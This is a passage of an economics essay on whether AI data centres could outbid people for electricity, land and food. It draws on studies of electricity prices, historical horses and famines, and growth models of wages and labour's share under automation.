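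However, food energy is only a small part of the energy people use, because growing, transporting and cooking food and heating homes also take energy. The world used about 177,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2024, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of about 2,500 watts per person, or 25 times what the body runs on. People also need land. The world has about 0.19 hectares (nearly half an acre) of cropland per person, and roughly twice as much pasture.

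| What one person uses | Amount | People whose use equals New Carlisle's |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy | 100 watts | 10.4 million |
| Energy of all kinds | 2,500 watts | 420,000 |
| Cropland | 0.19 hectares | 55,000 |

The last row assumes that solar farms supply the data centre and yield 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, which is typical of a sunny place. New Carlisle would then need about 100 square kilometres. That area is modest only because solar panels collect so much more energy than crops do. The field that feeds one person could produce about 19,000 watts of electricity, 190 times the energy in the food. If AI's owners could profit from every extra kilowatt-hour, they might pay much more for farmland than farmers could. But panels don't need fertile soil or rain, so developers could cover a lot of desert first.

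The average person's 2,500 watts come to about 7.5 kWh for each hour of an eight-hour working day, not far from the invented 10 kWh in the teacher's example. Our World in Data cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a request to an AI agent uses about 50 watt-hours if it involves reasoning. The energy behind one hour of human work could power about 150 such requests. To compete if AI could do every job and electricity were its only cost, a person would have to get as much done in an hour as AI does in 150 requests. The comparison is rough, because people could live on less than the world average and a kilowatt-hour of electricity is more useful than one of coal. But it suggests that humans would do badly if they competed with AI on energy use alone.

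### Chips or electricity?

Energy is currently a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment and puts its total cost at about $8.5 billion a year. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to electricity use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. The site would therefore use 7.1 billion kWh a year, at a cost of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total to about $9.1 billion, while computing equipment that lasted only three years would raise it to about $13 billion.

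This supports Smith for now, since most of the money goes on equipment that people don't need to stay alive. But 7% might still be too much. In the teacher's example, an AI-hour brings in 100 designs and uses 1 kWh. If energy makes up 7% of the cost, a kWh sells for 7 designs, so the teacher's 10 kWh cost her 70, and she earns only 10. In general, once AI has costs besides energy, the condition for living on a wage becomes

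*human output / AI output ≥ energy's share of AI's cost × human upkeep / AI upkeep*.

With energy at 7%, the teacher would have to produce 70% as much as an AI in her best task, but she produces only 10% as much. AI can't yet do everything real workers do, so they aren't in her position. If it could, expensive chips would reduce the competition for energy, but wages might still be too low to live on.

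Data centres are also difficult to outbid because energy is a small share of the cost of running AI. If the price of electricity tripled, running AI would cost about 14% more, while a household would pay three times as much for the same power. Data centres would keep buying, and households would have to cut back. But households are protected because a data centre has no use for more power than its chips can draw.

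In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) is more optimistic about the same fact. Companies that can pay for chips can probably also pay for new power plants, so the supply of electricity should grow with demand. So far, companies have had more trouble getting connected to the grid than paying for power. Some have installed their own gas turbines instead, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days this way.

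The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that with extremely advanced technology, people could overcome almost any other shortage by using energy, for example to recover minerals scattered through the environment. A chip shortage would then become an energy shortage, and Smith's AI-specific limit would disappear. But Pueyo also suggests that humans might remain the cheaper workers for jobs that need little strength or intelligence, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while electronics need scarce ones that take a great deal of energy to recover. This is speculative, and chips contain so little of the scarce elements that the effect may be small.

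### Household electricity

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data, and AI used about a third of that. AI's share of all energy, including fuel for heating and transport, was between 0.1% and 0.2%. That is probably too little to have much effect on world energy prices. But data centres cluster, and they use 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Studies of their effect on local electricity bills have produced conflicting results.

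One reason is that a new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, sells a billion kWh, and pays 5 cents to generate each one. It has to charge 15 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 250 million kWh. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, fixed costs drop from 10 cents per kWh to 8, and everyone pays 13 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines and divides the cost among all its customers, everyone pays 17 cents.

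Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that the growth of data centres lowered average American electricity rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, because it spread fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. They work for EPRI, a research group that utilities own (Latitude Media, *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates*), and utilities gain from selling more power. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growing demand was associated with lower rates.

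Other studies have found small increases. A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on 385 data centres found that new sites raised household prices by $1.70 per thousand kWh, about 4% of the total price rise from 2020 to 2025. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, the increase came from centres that rent space to other businesses, and the researchers found no clear effect from big technology companies' own centres. An MIT paper estimates that data centres raised household rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

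A Cornell study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026 is the most worrying for households. It estimates that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by almost 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Household bills rose by less because they also cover other costs, such as local power lines. But households also paid for much of the new grid. Across the four grids in the study, data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid about $3 billion. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion, but grid operators and utilities billed them for more than $16 billion. The formulas for sharing these costs are based on past consumption, so they don't account for data centres that haven't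 been built yet.

These studies cover different years, which may explain part of the disagreement. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, finds that average prices roughly kept up with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster than inflation in 2025, for several regional reasons as well as growing demand. If data centres keep growing faster than the grid, new lines will be needed more often, as in the 17-cent case. The largest of these increases is still far smaller than the two-hundredfold rise that ruins the teacher.

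### Memory chips, water and farmland

AI has had a much larger effect on the price of memory chips, which phones, laptops and data centres all need. In *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), the market research firm IDC blamed a shortage of these chips on demand from AI data centres. A year later, AI orders and long-term contracts took up about half of the world's capacity to make memory, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). IDC now expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7% from 2025, and $682 in 2027.

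Part of that rise comes from fewer cheap phones being sold, which pushes up the average even if no phone changes price. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, as reported in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, expects total phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the drop IDC forecasts.

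The shortage is a problem for Smith's argument, which relies on chips being scarce in a way that doesn't affect humans. When AI companies run short of chips, they buy up memory that phone makers also want. The poorest buyers lose the most. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 3% in the United States. That could cause real hardship in places where people use phones to bank and find work. But people don't starve because they lack a phone, and manufacturers can build more memory factories. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

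Water is a necessity, but AI still uses little of it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres in 2023, and American farms draw about that much for irrigation every four hours. Disputes over water are mostly local, because low national use doesn't help a town whose supply is shrinking. Disputes over land are mostly local too. Data centre buildings cover very little land compared with farms, but some towns object to losing the fields around them. Food is the thing people can least do without, and there is no clear sign yet that AI has made it more expensive.

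### Limits on data centres

American voters and governments have begun to restrict data centres. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Four very large centres were already operating in the state, and developers had applied to build 39 more. In early December, a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

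Maine's legislature had gone further in April, passing a ban on data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and the House's 72 to 65 vote to override her fell short of the required two thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). Mills did sign a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives (Office of Governor Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

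Local limits have spread faster. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Many of these measures cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. One in Kansas bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). That is about as much as 1,200 Americans use at home.

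US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed banning AI data centres until the country has safeguards in place (Ryan, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The House of Representatives has passed a milder bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to cover the cost of the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In March, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need (Kantra, *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*).

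These measures fall short of the limit Smith has in mind, which would reserve enough energy and land for people however valuable AI became. A developer who can't build in New York can build elsewhere. At the end of 2025, the New York and New Jersey market had only 657 megawatts in operation, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. A 25-megawatt cap may only lead companies to build more, smaller sites. If data centres had to pay their full costs, households would stop subsidizing them but could still be outbid by them. Local limits also make existing data centres more valuable by protecting them from new competitors, as National Law Review notes. The owners benefit from that scarcity, and a tax would bring some of the money to the public.

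Still, voters acted when the effect on their bills was, in many places, a few per cent at most. If AI ever began to threaten a democracy's food supply, voters would probably act then too.

### What happened to the horses

Horses could not protect themselves this way when engines replaced them. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules around 1915. The number fell to about 19 million by 1930, 14 million by 1940 and 3 million by 1960.

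Horses used cropland as well as the city land and human labour that Smith emphasizes. Around 1915, growing their feed took about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the cropland American farmers harvested. A horse has to eat even on days it doesn't work, while a tractor burns fuel only when it runs. A farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor could grow food for sale on the land that had fed them, and he no longer had to spend time looking after them.

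In Korinek's model, workers are safe if machines don't need any of the fixed resources that the workers consume. Engines ran on petroleum rather than oats, so they didn't compete with horses for energy. This didn't protect the horses, because people owned the land that fed them and wanted it for other things. Humans who own no land could face the same problem even if AI needed no food or farmland, since landowners might prefer to use the land for something else.

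The change from horses to tractors took more than forty years. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode point out that as tractors spread, horses and their feed became cheaper, which made it worthwhile for some farmers to keep using horses. Humans might also keep their jobs for a while by accepting less pay. But human upkeep, unlike horse feed, could become more expensive if AI and people needed the same energy.

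The biggest difference from horses is that humans own the farms and power stations, at least for now, and even people without property can vote for a tax or a limit on data centres. Horses had no property or vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. The United States has six or seven million horses today, more than in 1960, because people like to ride them and watch them race. Humans who lost both their property and their political power would depend on AI for the same kind of affection.

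### Famines in the middle of trade

Famines are a closer parallel, because their victims could own property and sell their work. After the rains failed in southern India in 1876, famine killed between five and ten million people in about two years. Meanwhile, merchants exported a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat from India to Europe in 1877 and 1878, according to Mike Davis's *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001). That wheat could have fed about two million people for a year at a pound a day, the grain ration on the government's harshest relief works.

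Historians disagree about how much the exports mattered. Davis blames a colonial government that refused to interfere with trade, and railways that let merchants carry grain out of hungry districts to wherever it would sell for more. Michelle McAlpin, who studied western India, concluded that railways and markets made famines less deadly over time because they also brought grain in. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson also found that a shortage of rain caused far fewer deaths in a district once it had a railway. Tirthankar Roy gives more weight to the climate and to a government that knew too little and could do too little. The exports were a small part of India's total harvest, so they can't explain the famine by themselves. But nobody disputes that railways carried grain towards buyers and that many of the hungry couldn't afford it.

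Sen built his theory of famine around this loss of buying power. He uses "entitlement" to mean everything a person can legally obtain with what she owns, grows, earns or receives from the state. She starves if that no longer includes enough food, whether or not food is scarce overall. This can happen because other people get richer, as in Bengal in 1943, or because the victims' incomes collapse. The commission that investigated the Indian famine of 1876 reported that drought first stopped work in the fields, so labourers lost their wages just as grain became expensive.

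Sen found an even clearer case in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973. Farmers there had lost their crops and had so little money to spend that food prices hardly rose, so anyone watching only prices would have missed the famine. Some food left the province because people elsewhere could pay for it.

Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, argue that Sen underestimated the real shortage of rice in Bengal in 1943. Their criticism is important for explaining that famine, but AI could leave people who compete with it less able to buy food with or without a shortage. It could cause a shortage by taking land away from farming, and it could also raise other buyers' incomes or put people out of work.

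European demand for Indian wheat was limited by how much bread people could eat, but AI's demand for energy may have no such limit. In that respect, humans competing with AI could be worse off than Indians were in 1876. They are in a better political position, though, because Indians couldn't vote out their British rulers. Sen later observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine, since a government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent one.

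But elections mainly protect the people who can vote in them. The United States turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol, largely because the law requires fuel companies to blend biofuels into their fuel. Replacing horses with engines freed farmland, but some of it now grows fuel. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels in recent famines to show how people might starve in a booming economy if richer buyers wanted the same land. Economists dispute how far biofuels were to blame when food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, but many of the people who suffered most lived in poor countries and had no say in American fuel policy. If AI made food expensive worldwide, limits on data centres in Ohio might do little to help families in Kenya.

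### The prices that would settle it

Smith's hopes and Barnett's fears imply different trends in how much food, energy and land people can buy with an hour's work. American households paid about 18.3 cents per kWh in July 2026, according to EconoTimes, so an hour's work at $30 could buy about 160 kWh. If this number fell for many years in many countries while the economy grew, that would be strong evidence that AI was pricing people out. Rice or rent would be a better measure than electricity, particularly for the lowest-paid workers, who would run into trouble long before the average worker did.

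Electricity's share of the cost of AI could be an earlier warning sign. In Epoch AI's model, that share would reach half only if the price of electricity rose more than thirteenfold, to about $1.12 per kWh, or if everything else became about thirteen times cheaper. Other costs could fall that far if AI and robots learned to build chips and factories very cheaply. Companies might then scrap large numbers of working chips to free up power for better ones. That would mean power had become scarcer than chips, and households were bidding against companies that could use every extra kilowatt-hour to run more AI.

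## Can growth outpace scarcity?

Even if AI companies bid up the price of electricity, people will be better off as long as their incomes rise faster than their bills. Wages could rise even while labour's share of output shrinks, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by that share. American workers receive about 60% of output as pay. If output per worker grew by 20% a year for 20 years, it would rise 38-fold, and labour's share could fall to 1.6% before the average wage dropped below where it started. Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that almost every economic model predicts both a large rise in output and a large fall in labour's share, but the models differ on which is larger.

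### How the wage and the share can move apart

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) derives one condition for AI to lower labour's share and another for it to raise the wage. In the model, firms combine physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, with work that either humans or AI can do. Physical capital's share of output is *α*. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, *σ*, measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If *σ* is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to labour leads firms to use about 2% more AI for each hour of human work.

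More AI lowers labour's share if *σ* is above 1, and it raises the wage if *σ* is below 1/*α*. Yango sets *σ* at 2 and *α* at 0.33, so 1/*α* is about 3.03. For any *σ* between 1 and 3.03, more AI both raises wages and lowers labour's share. The table shows the effect of a 10% increase in the amount of AI when physical capital and human working hours stay the same.

| *σ* | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
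|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.38% | +1.90% | +0.52% |
| 2 (Yango's baseline) | +1.38% | +0.35% | −1.03% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −0.27% | −1.65% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.38% | −0.68% | −2.06% |

In the baseline, AI accounts for about 21% of the value of AI and human work combined. The other rows use Yango's formula with the same 21%. In each row, the change in the wage is the gain in output plus the change in labour's share.

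The wage can fall because the table holds physical capital fixed, so more AI means less equipment for each worker or AI. If investors could add equipment as fast as AI grew, the wage would hold steady even if AI were a perfect substitute for humans. But investors can't add land. If *α* were land's share of income, at one tenth, more AI would raise the wage for any *σ* below 10 and lower it for any *σ* above 10. A small share for land therefore protects wages if AI is only a fairly good substitute for people, but not if it is a perfect one.

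Yango considers values of *σ* above 3.03 implausible, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. Those estimates are based on machines that could do some parts of a job and needed people for the rest. They are therefore reasonable evidence about the AI of the next few years, but weak evidence about AGI, which by definition needs no help from people.

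### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as automation goes from partial to full. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage in any of them limits output.

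Automation raises wages at first. When machines take over a task, plentiful capital does work that scarce labour used to do, and people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do yet. Everything else depends on those tasks, so they pay well. But as fewer tasks are left for people, more workers crowd into each one, and eventually this pulls wages down faster than higher output raises them. In the end, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some have to do tasks that machines can also do. Every worker then earns only what a machine earns for the same work.

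Investment can delay this. Suppose we measure capital so that one unit does as much of a task as one worker. Labour stays scarcer than capital, and better paid, as long as

*capital per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ)*,

where *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs more than 9 units of capital per worker. At 99% it needs more than 99, and at 100% no amount is enough. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with 10 units of capital per worker, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%.

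Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows faster than the list of human tasks shrinks. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, with the values from their simulations, to an economy where some tasks always remain for humans.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
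| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse |

In this example, faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Beyond that, investment can't keep up, because the capital stock can't grow by more than 18% a year in the long run. At 12%, wages still double about every six years, but output grows faster and labour's share of it shrinks towards zero.

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with AGI arriving after 20 years and after 5. With their figures, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, or 36% of its starting level, and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. In the five-year version, the collapse comes after about three years, when only humans can still do some tasks. In another simulation, machines quickly take over most tasks but leave many difficult ones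 to humans. Wages collapse there too but recover from about the ninth year, once investment catches up.

Wages do worse when a resource is in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh rerun their slowest scenario, in which machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks a year, with a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of income. Wages rise forever in the original version, but with the fixed resource they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so investors stop building once another machine would earn only enough to cover its interest and wear. A worker's pay ends up at that same amount, 0.14 units with their figures.

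Automation is the only technical progress in these simulations, so they leave out one important way to escape scarcity. When Korinek and Suh also let AI speed up research, wages and the returns to capital both rise. But that version has no fixed resource, so it doesn't show whether research could offset a shortage of land.

### A wage set by the price of computing

Restrepo also concludes that labour's share goes to zero, but he is more optimistic about wages. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

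If only humans did some kind of bottleneck work, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until using compute for it was worthwhile. AI therefore ends up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. An hour of human labour is then worth the compute it saves. Suppose it takes 2 units of compute to reproduce what a worker does in an hour, and another unit of compute anywhere in the economy adds $30 of output. The worker earns $60 an hour. An employer wouldn't pay more, because compute would be cheaper, and if she earned less, another employer could profit by hiring her and using the compute she saves elsewhere. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise AI would take over that work.

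In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

*A × (Q + H)*,

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit. Labour's share is *H / (Q + H)*. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, which makes about 8 × 10^27 for everyone alive. The world's computers can perform about 10^21. If they ever had a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, labour would receive about 1% of output. But *Q* doesn't affect the wage, which is *A* multiplied by the compute it takes to replace the worker. Adding computers makes the economy bigger without making workers richer or poorer.

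Wages can keep growing if *A* grows. In a second version of the model, Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, which raises the output from every unit of compute. If compute grows by 30% a year and discoveries get harder at a moderate rate, technology might improve by 10% a year and output grow by 40%. His formula implies that production workers' wages would also grow by 10% a year, even as labour's share vanished. However, Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so this version leaves out fixed resources, as does Korinek and Suh's version with faster research.

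In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt this assumption. They argue that his results would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also question his finding that workers as a group gain from AGI. He compares full automation with no automation, but workers today already benefit from machines that do part of their jobs. Going from partial to full automation could make them worse off, as it does in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

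The transition might be slow. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that moving about and handling objects is harder for machines than reasoning. In the paper's example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute to automate as office work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over office work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and in between workers keep about half of all income. The delay depends heavily on how fast compute grows, and if compute doubled every year, AI would take over physical work after about 27 years. Labour keeps a lasting share of income only if AI can never do some essential task or if compute stops growing, and AGI rules out the first.

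### Who receives the gains

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives a more general reason to expect technology to raise wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 40 go to the owners of machines, to cover interest and wear, and 60 go to workers. A new technology then raises output to 110 with the same machines and people. The machine owners can't keep the extra 10, because if machines earned more than the going rate of interest, investors would build more of them until the return fell back. Workers are the only input that investors can't add, so wages rise to 70. Any additional machines produce just enough to cover their own interest and wear, so they don't reduce what workers get.

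The argument requires competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and constant returns to scale (doubling labour and capital doubles output). It concerns the average wage, so some groups may still lose. With several kinds of goods, average wages are sure to rise only if machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning say most data support this condition.

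A fixed resource breaks the assumption of constant returns, because doubling labour and machines doesn't double output if the amount of land stays the same. Suppose the 60 units left after paying for machines consist of 50 in wages and 10 in rent. When output rises to 110, wages and rent together must still rise to 70, but wages might fall to 45 while rent rises to 25. Caselli and Manning mention this possibility, using the example of a rare mineral that robots require. They note that this argument differs from the usual fears about technology, but Korinek and Barnett do make it.

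Restrepo reaches the same result in a footnote. He writes that even if AGI doesn't expand the supply of land, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. He finds this reassuring because people own these resources, just as they own their labour. People do own them as a group, but the teacher in the energy example owns only her labour, and the gains could all go to her neighbour with the power plant. A tax on fixed resources could give her some of that money.

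Caselli and Manning also set aside the case of robots that are identical to people. Labour would then no longer be scarce, and if no other resource were fixed, nothing would limit production. Wages and prices would fall to zero in what they call an economy of "total abundance". They say their method can't show how an economy would get there, so their main result doesn't cover AGI. Even before that point, investment may help workers less than Korinek and Suh's race suggests if plentiful computing power leads companies to invent more ways to replace people. Economists usually expect more capital to raise wages, but according to Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, this depends on the extra capital not changing which technologies companies develop and use.

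### Cheap goods don't always make land expensive

If AI makes most goods nearly free, people might be expected to spend the savings on land and bid up its price. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this depends on how much more of the cheap goods they buy. People in the model want an automated good, a scarce good in fixed supply, such as land, and an ordinary good. Total rent on the scarce good is

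*(β / γ) × (M − qX)*.

*M* is the economy's total stock of ordinary resources. *X* is the quantity of automated goods people buy, and *q* is the amount of resources needed to make each one, so *qX* is the total used to make them. *β* and *γ* measure how much people care about the scarce good and the ordinary good. Rent rises only if *qX* falls.

Suppose *M* is 100, people care equally about land and ordinary goods, and automated goods use up 40 units of resources, which makes the total rent 60. AI then cuts the resources needed to make each automated good to a tenth. If people buy five times as many, the goods use only 20 units and rent rises to 80. If they buy ten times as many, the goods still use 40 units and rent stays at 60. If they buy twenty times as many, the goods use 80 units and rent falls to 20.

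Song's simulations start each person with 10 units of resources and vary how quickly people lose interest in additional automated goods. When they lose interest quickly, the price of the scarce good rises by 7.131 units. When they lose interest slowly, it falls by 3.716. In the case exactly between these two, spending on automated goods stays the same, and so does the price of the scarce good.

Song's result gives good reason to doubt that cheap AI must drive up rents. But in the model, automated goods use none of the scarce good, so when people spend more on software, they simply have less left to bid for land. Real software runs in data centres, which use electricity and have already raised some local electricity prices. If people bought twenty times as much of something that takes energy to produce, the price of energy could rise even as they spent less on everything else. The model also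 leaves out AIs that want land for their own purposes.

Song makes the related point that compute doesn't always stay expensive when its supply is fixed, and this applies to other resources too. In one simulation, people want only a certain amount of the automated good, and better technology gets more of it from the same compute, so income from owning compute falls from about 64 units almost to zero. In another, compute sets a hard limit on how much of the good anyone can have, and this income rises from about 446 to 607. Farmland could become cheap as compute does in the first simulation, because people can eat only so much and technology can raise the yield of each acre. Energy is more likely to resemble compute in the second if AI always has a use for more.

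Growth in the total economy also doesn't ensure that everyone gets some of what is scarce. If total spending on automated goods has settled, a person's share of the scarce good is

*(1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership*.

Purchasing power here means what people have left after buying automated goods, excluding rent from the scarce good. Ownership means owning the scarce good, and *δ* is *β / (β + γ)*, which is a half if people care equally about land and ordinary goods. In a town of a hundred people where *δ* is a half, a worker with 0.05% of the purchasing power and no land can afford to use 0.025% of the land, a fortieth of an equal share. If everyone owned an equal amount of land, she could afford to use 0.525% on the same wage, about half an equal share.

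Dividing land equally doesn't always reduce inequality, however. If the people who own the most land have the lowest incomes from other sources, their land may keep them level with everyone else. In one of Song's simulations, where differences in land exactly offset differences in other income, everyone has equal access to the scarce good until a reform divides the land equally. The landowners who had little other income are then worse off than their neighbours.

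### Why today's jobs can't settle the question

The most detailed recent evidence on employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

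Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but held steady or grew where AI mainly helps people do their work.

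Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between these occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. They also found that base pay had changed little. Wage figures can therefore miss part of the harm, because someone who isn't hired has no wage to record. A fair test of whether workers are gaining would count these people as earning nothing.

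Even perfect data on today's economy wouldn't show what happens after full automation, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise steeply until shortly before they collapse. Strong wage growth before full automation would fit Barnett's and Smith's views equally well.

Changes in how companies work could also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms whose output depends on how skilled their workers are and how well those workers coordinate. In its main example, firms of about six human coders are the most productive. As workers coordinate better, the most productive size grows to tens and then hundreds. Beyond a certain threshold of coordination, adding workers always raises output per worker. If AI agents crossed that threshold, all-AI firms could rapidly outcompete human ones, even though employment had changed only gradually while AI was joining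 existing firms. Imas and colleagues think today's AI agents still coordinate poorly, which would explain why AI that already beats people on many tests has had so little effect on employment.

### What to measure

Whether wages buy more food and energy over time depends on growth in output per worker, the change in labour's share of output, and the price of food and energy relative to everything else. Suppose output per worker grows by 10% in a year and labour's share falls by 4%, say from 60% to 57.6%. Average wages then rise by 5.6%, measured in everything the economy produces. If food and energy become 3% more expensive relative to other things, wages still buy about 2.5% more of them. If they become 8% more expensive, wages buy about 2% less of them, despite the same growth in output and average wages.

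Labour's share of income shows how much people depend on work for their income. If it fell from 60% to 20%, most income would come from owning things, and people who owned nothing would get a much smaller share of any further growth. But labour's share can't show by itself whether workers are getting poorer, as Yango's baseline demonstrates.

The share of income that goes to land and other fixed resources helps to show who gains when labour's share falls. If land's share stayed the same, the money would be going to the owners of chips, machines and AI companies. Investors can build more of these, and competition might eventually reduce what their owners earn. If land's share rose, the cause would be a shortage that investment can't fix. A steady share for land can be misleading, though, because in Barnett's formula it never changes, even as an hour's work rents less and less land. Economists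 would therefore also need to track rents and crop yields, to see whether the number of people each acre feeds was rising as fast as its rent.
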